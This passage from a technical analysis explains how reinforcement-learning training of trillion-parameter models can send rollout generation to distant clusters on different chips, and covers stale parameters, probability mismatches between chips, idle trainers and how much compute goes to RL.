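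Jiang and colleagues took 87.5 minutes to send a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions, but only 2.5 to 5 minutes to send and install the changes. The trainer used Nvidia GB300s and the rollout machines used older H100s. The trillion-parameter model was artificial, so this test can measure traffic but not learning.

Cursor's run is better evidence, because it produced a working model, Composer 2. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts on three and sometimes four clusters around the world. After every training step, Cursor uploaded a few gigabytes of model changes to cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them, so none needed a direct connection to the trainer. Some rollout and testing services failed during the run without stopping the training.

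Two companies' systems contributed to the same training run for Composer 2. The companies were partners rather than rivals, and Cursor's trainer made all the parameter updates.

### Using different chips

A rollout machine only has to run the model. It needs no software for the backward pass or the optimizer, and no collective library that works with the trainer's chips. That removes the most serious obstacle to mixing Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware.

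Chen and Patel reported in October 2026 that Anthropic generates rollouts on Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips. This shows that Trainium's software is good enough for generating rollouts, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic combined these chips with a trainer on another make of chip.

Trainium's design also suits text generation. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token, so memory bandwidth often matters more than peak arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Trainium2's high memory bandwidth for its cost suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per generated token in some tests.

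Adding another make of chip is also getting faster. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Anthropic's model got the prompt-processing part of this software running on AMD GPUs in about three days. Such work used to take up to 12 months. A complete rollout system would take longer.

### Rollouts from outdated parameters

If the trainer waits for every rollout before each update, its chips are often idle, so most large systems let it continue while rollouts are under way. By the time a rollout arrives, the model that produced it may be several updates old. Learning from rollouts that are too old can make training unstable.

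Developers limit this delay. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum of eight training steps, while Chen, Cheang and Patel allowed up to 16 in some experiments in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (2026). Cursor also switches rollout machines to new parameters mid-attempt, so at least the later part of the attempt uses newer parameters.

Distance need not add much to the delay when training steps are long. A step of reinforcement learning for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 took almost four hours, according to figures that Jiang and colleagues cite, so taking five minutes to deliver new parameters would add only about 2%. If steps took one minute, the same five minutes would put the rollout machines five versions behind.

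Interrupted tasks cause a further problem. A newer version of the model may have to continue work that an older version left half finished, such as a program with some files already edited, so the final score reflects both versions' decisions. Chen, Cheang and Patel suspected that this contributed to a low success rate in one experiment.

### When the chips disagree about probabilities

Even with identical parameters, a rollout machine and the trainer can calculate slightly different probabilities, because their chips and software round numbers differently. If the rollout machine gives a word a probability of 50% and the trainer gives it 40%, the word appears 25% more often in the rollouts than it would if the trainer had generated them. The trainer can correct for this by giving the word less weight, but large corrections make learning less reliable.

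Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. Even a tiny one can send a token to a different expert, which may change the result much more than the rounding itself. Cursor's rollout machines therefore report which experts they used, and the trainer normally uses the same ones.

Cursor also found that a fast, approximate form of division in its 4-bit calculations made training break down after about a hundred steps. Exact division solved the problem. Cursor could make this change because it wrote its own kernels for Nvidia's chips. With several makes of chip, engineers would have to find and fix such problems separately on each.

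However, different number formats don't always make the mismatch worse. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters at the company Applied Compute. The trainer used 16-bit numbers, and its probabilities differed from the rollout machines' by about the same amount whether those machines used 16-bit numbers or mostly 4-bit ones. Feng and Bertoncini suspect that Kimi K3 is unusually tolerant of mixed formats because more than half the parameters it uses for each token stay in 16 bits.

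Feng and Bertoncini also found a fault unrelated to rounding. To save time, their rollout software multiplied some parameters together in advance and stored the results. When new parameters arrived, it kept using the old results, which corrupted the rollouts without any error message. Every make of chip has its own software with its own shortcuts, so a pool's operators would have to test each make's software after a parameter update as well as at the start.

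None of these experiments measured the mismatch between, say, an Nvidia trainer and Trainium rollout machines. A developer with access to both could measure it cheaply before starting a large run, by putting the same attempts through both systems and comparing the probabilities they assign to each token.

### Slow tasks and idle trainers

Generating rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. It took 87% of the time in a step for Kimi K2, and Ye and colleagues cite cases above 90%. Extra machines for rollouts are therefore useful, but only if they produce attempts the model can learn from.

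In one of Chen, Cheang and Patel's experiments, 192 GPUs generated rollouts for 64 trainer GPUs. The trainer GPUs could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received 1.95, so they were idle 30% of the time. About 270 rollout GPUs of the same speed would have kept them busy. The system also started more rollouts than it needed and threw away 60% of them, mostly to avoid waiting for the slowest.

In another experiment, the trainer was idle 74% of the time. More machines would have helped, and so would harder problems, because the model learned nothing from the 55% of problems that it solved on every attempt.

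Extra machines can't shorten a single long task. In a third experiment, one attempt took 7,500 seconds, or more than two hours. As developers train models on longer tasks, each attempt will span more parameter updates unless the training steps become longer too.

### The trainer is still one tightly connected machine

Generating rollouts elsewhere doesn't reduce the traffic inside the trainer. A trainer too large for one campus would have the same network problems as any other synchronous run.

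Loosely synchronised training could help here as well. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a version of DiLoCo in which each trainer sent only changes large enough to alter the 16-bit parameters and saved the rest for later merges. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each trainer's message from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes. The method matched ordinary DiLoCo's results on four models, but all were far smaller than leading models.

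### How much computing goes to reinforcement learning?

Leading developers don't publish the share of their training computing that goes to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI describes the public data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. The clearest figure is for a specialised model, Cursor's Composer 1.5. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more computing for the model's reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining its base model. Cursor may not be typical, because it started from an existing model and concentrates on coding.

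Anthropic's accounts give only a loose upper limit on its spending on reinforcement learning. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), but that category also includes pretraining and many experiments that never lead to a product.

Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning would take two-thirds of the chip time if both stages used the same number of operations.

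Chip time is the more useful measure for a pool. If reinforcement learning took half of a model's chip time and rollouts took 80% of that half, the developer could move 40% of the total to distant campuses with modest network links and different chips. The other 60% would still need one large campus or one of the harder ways of connecting several.
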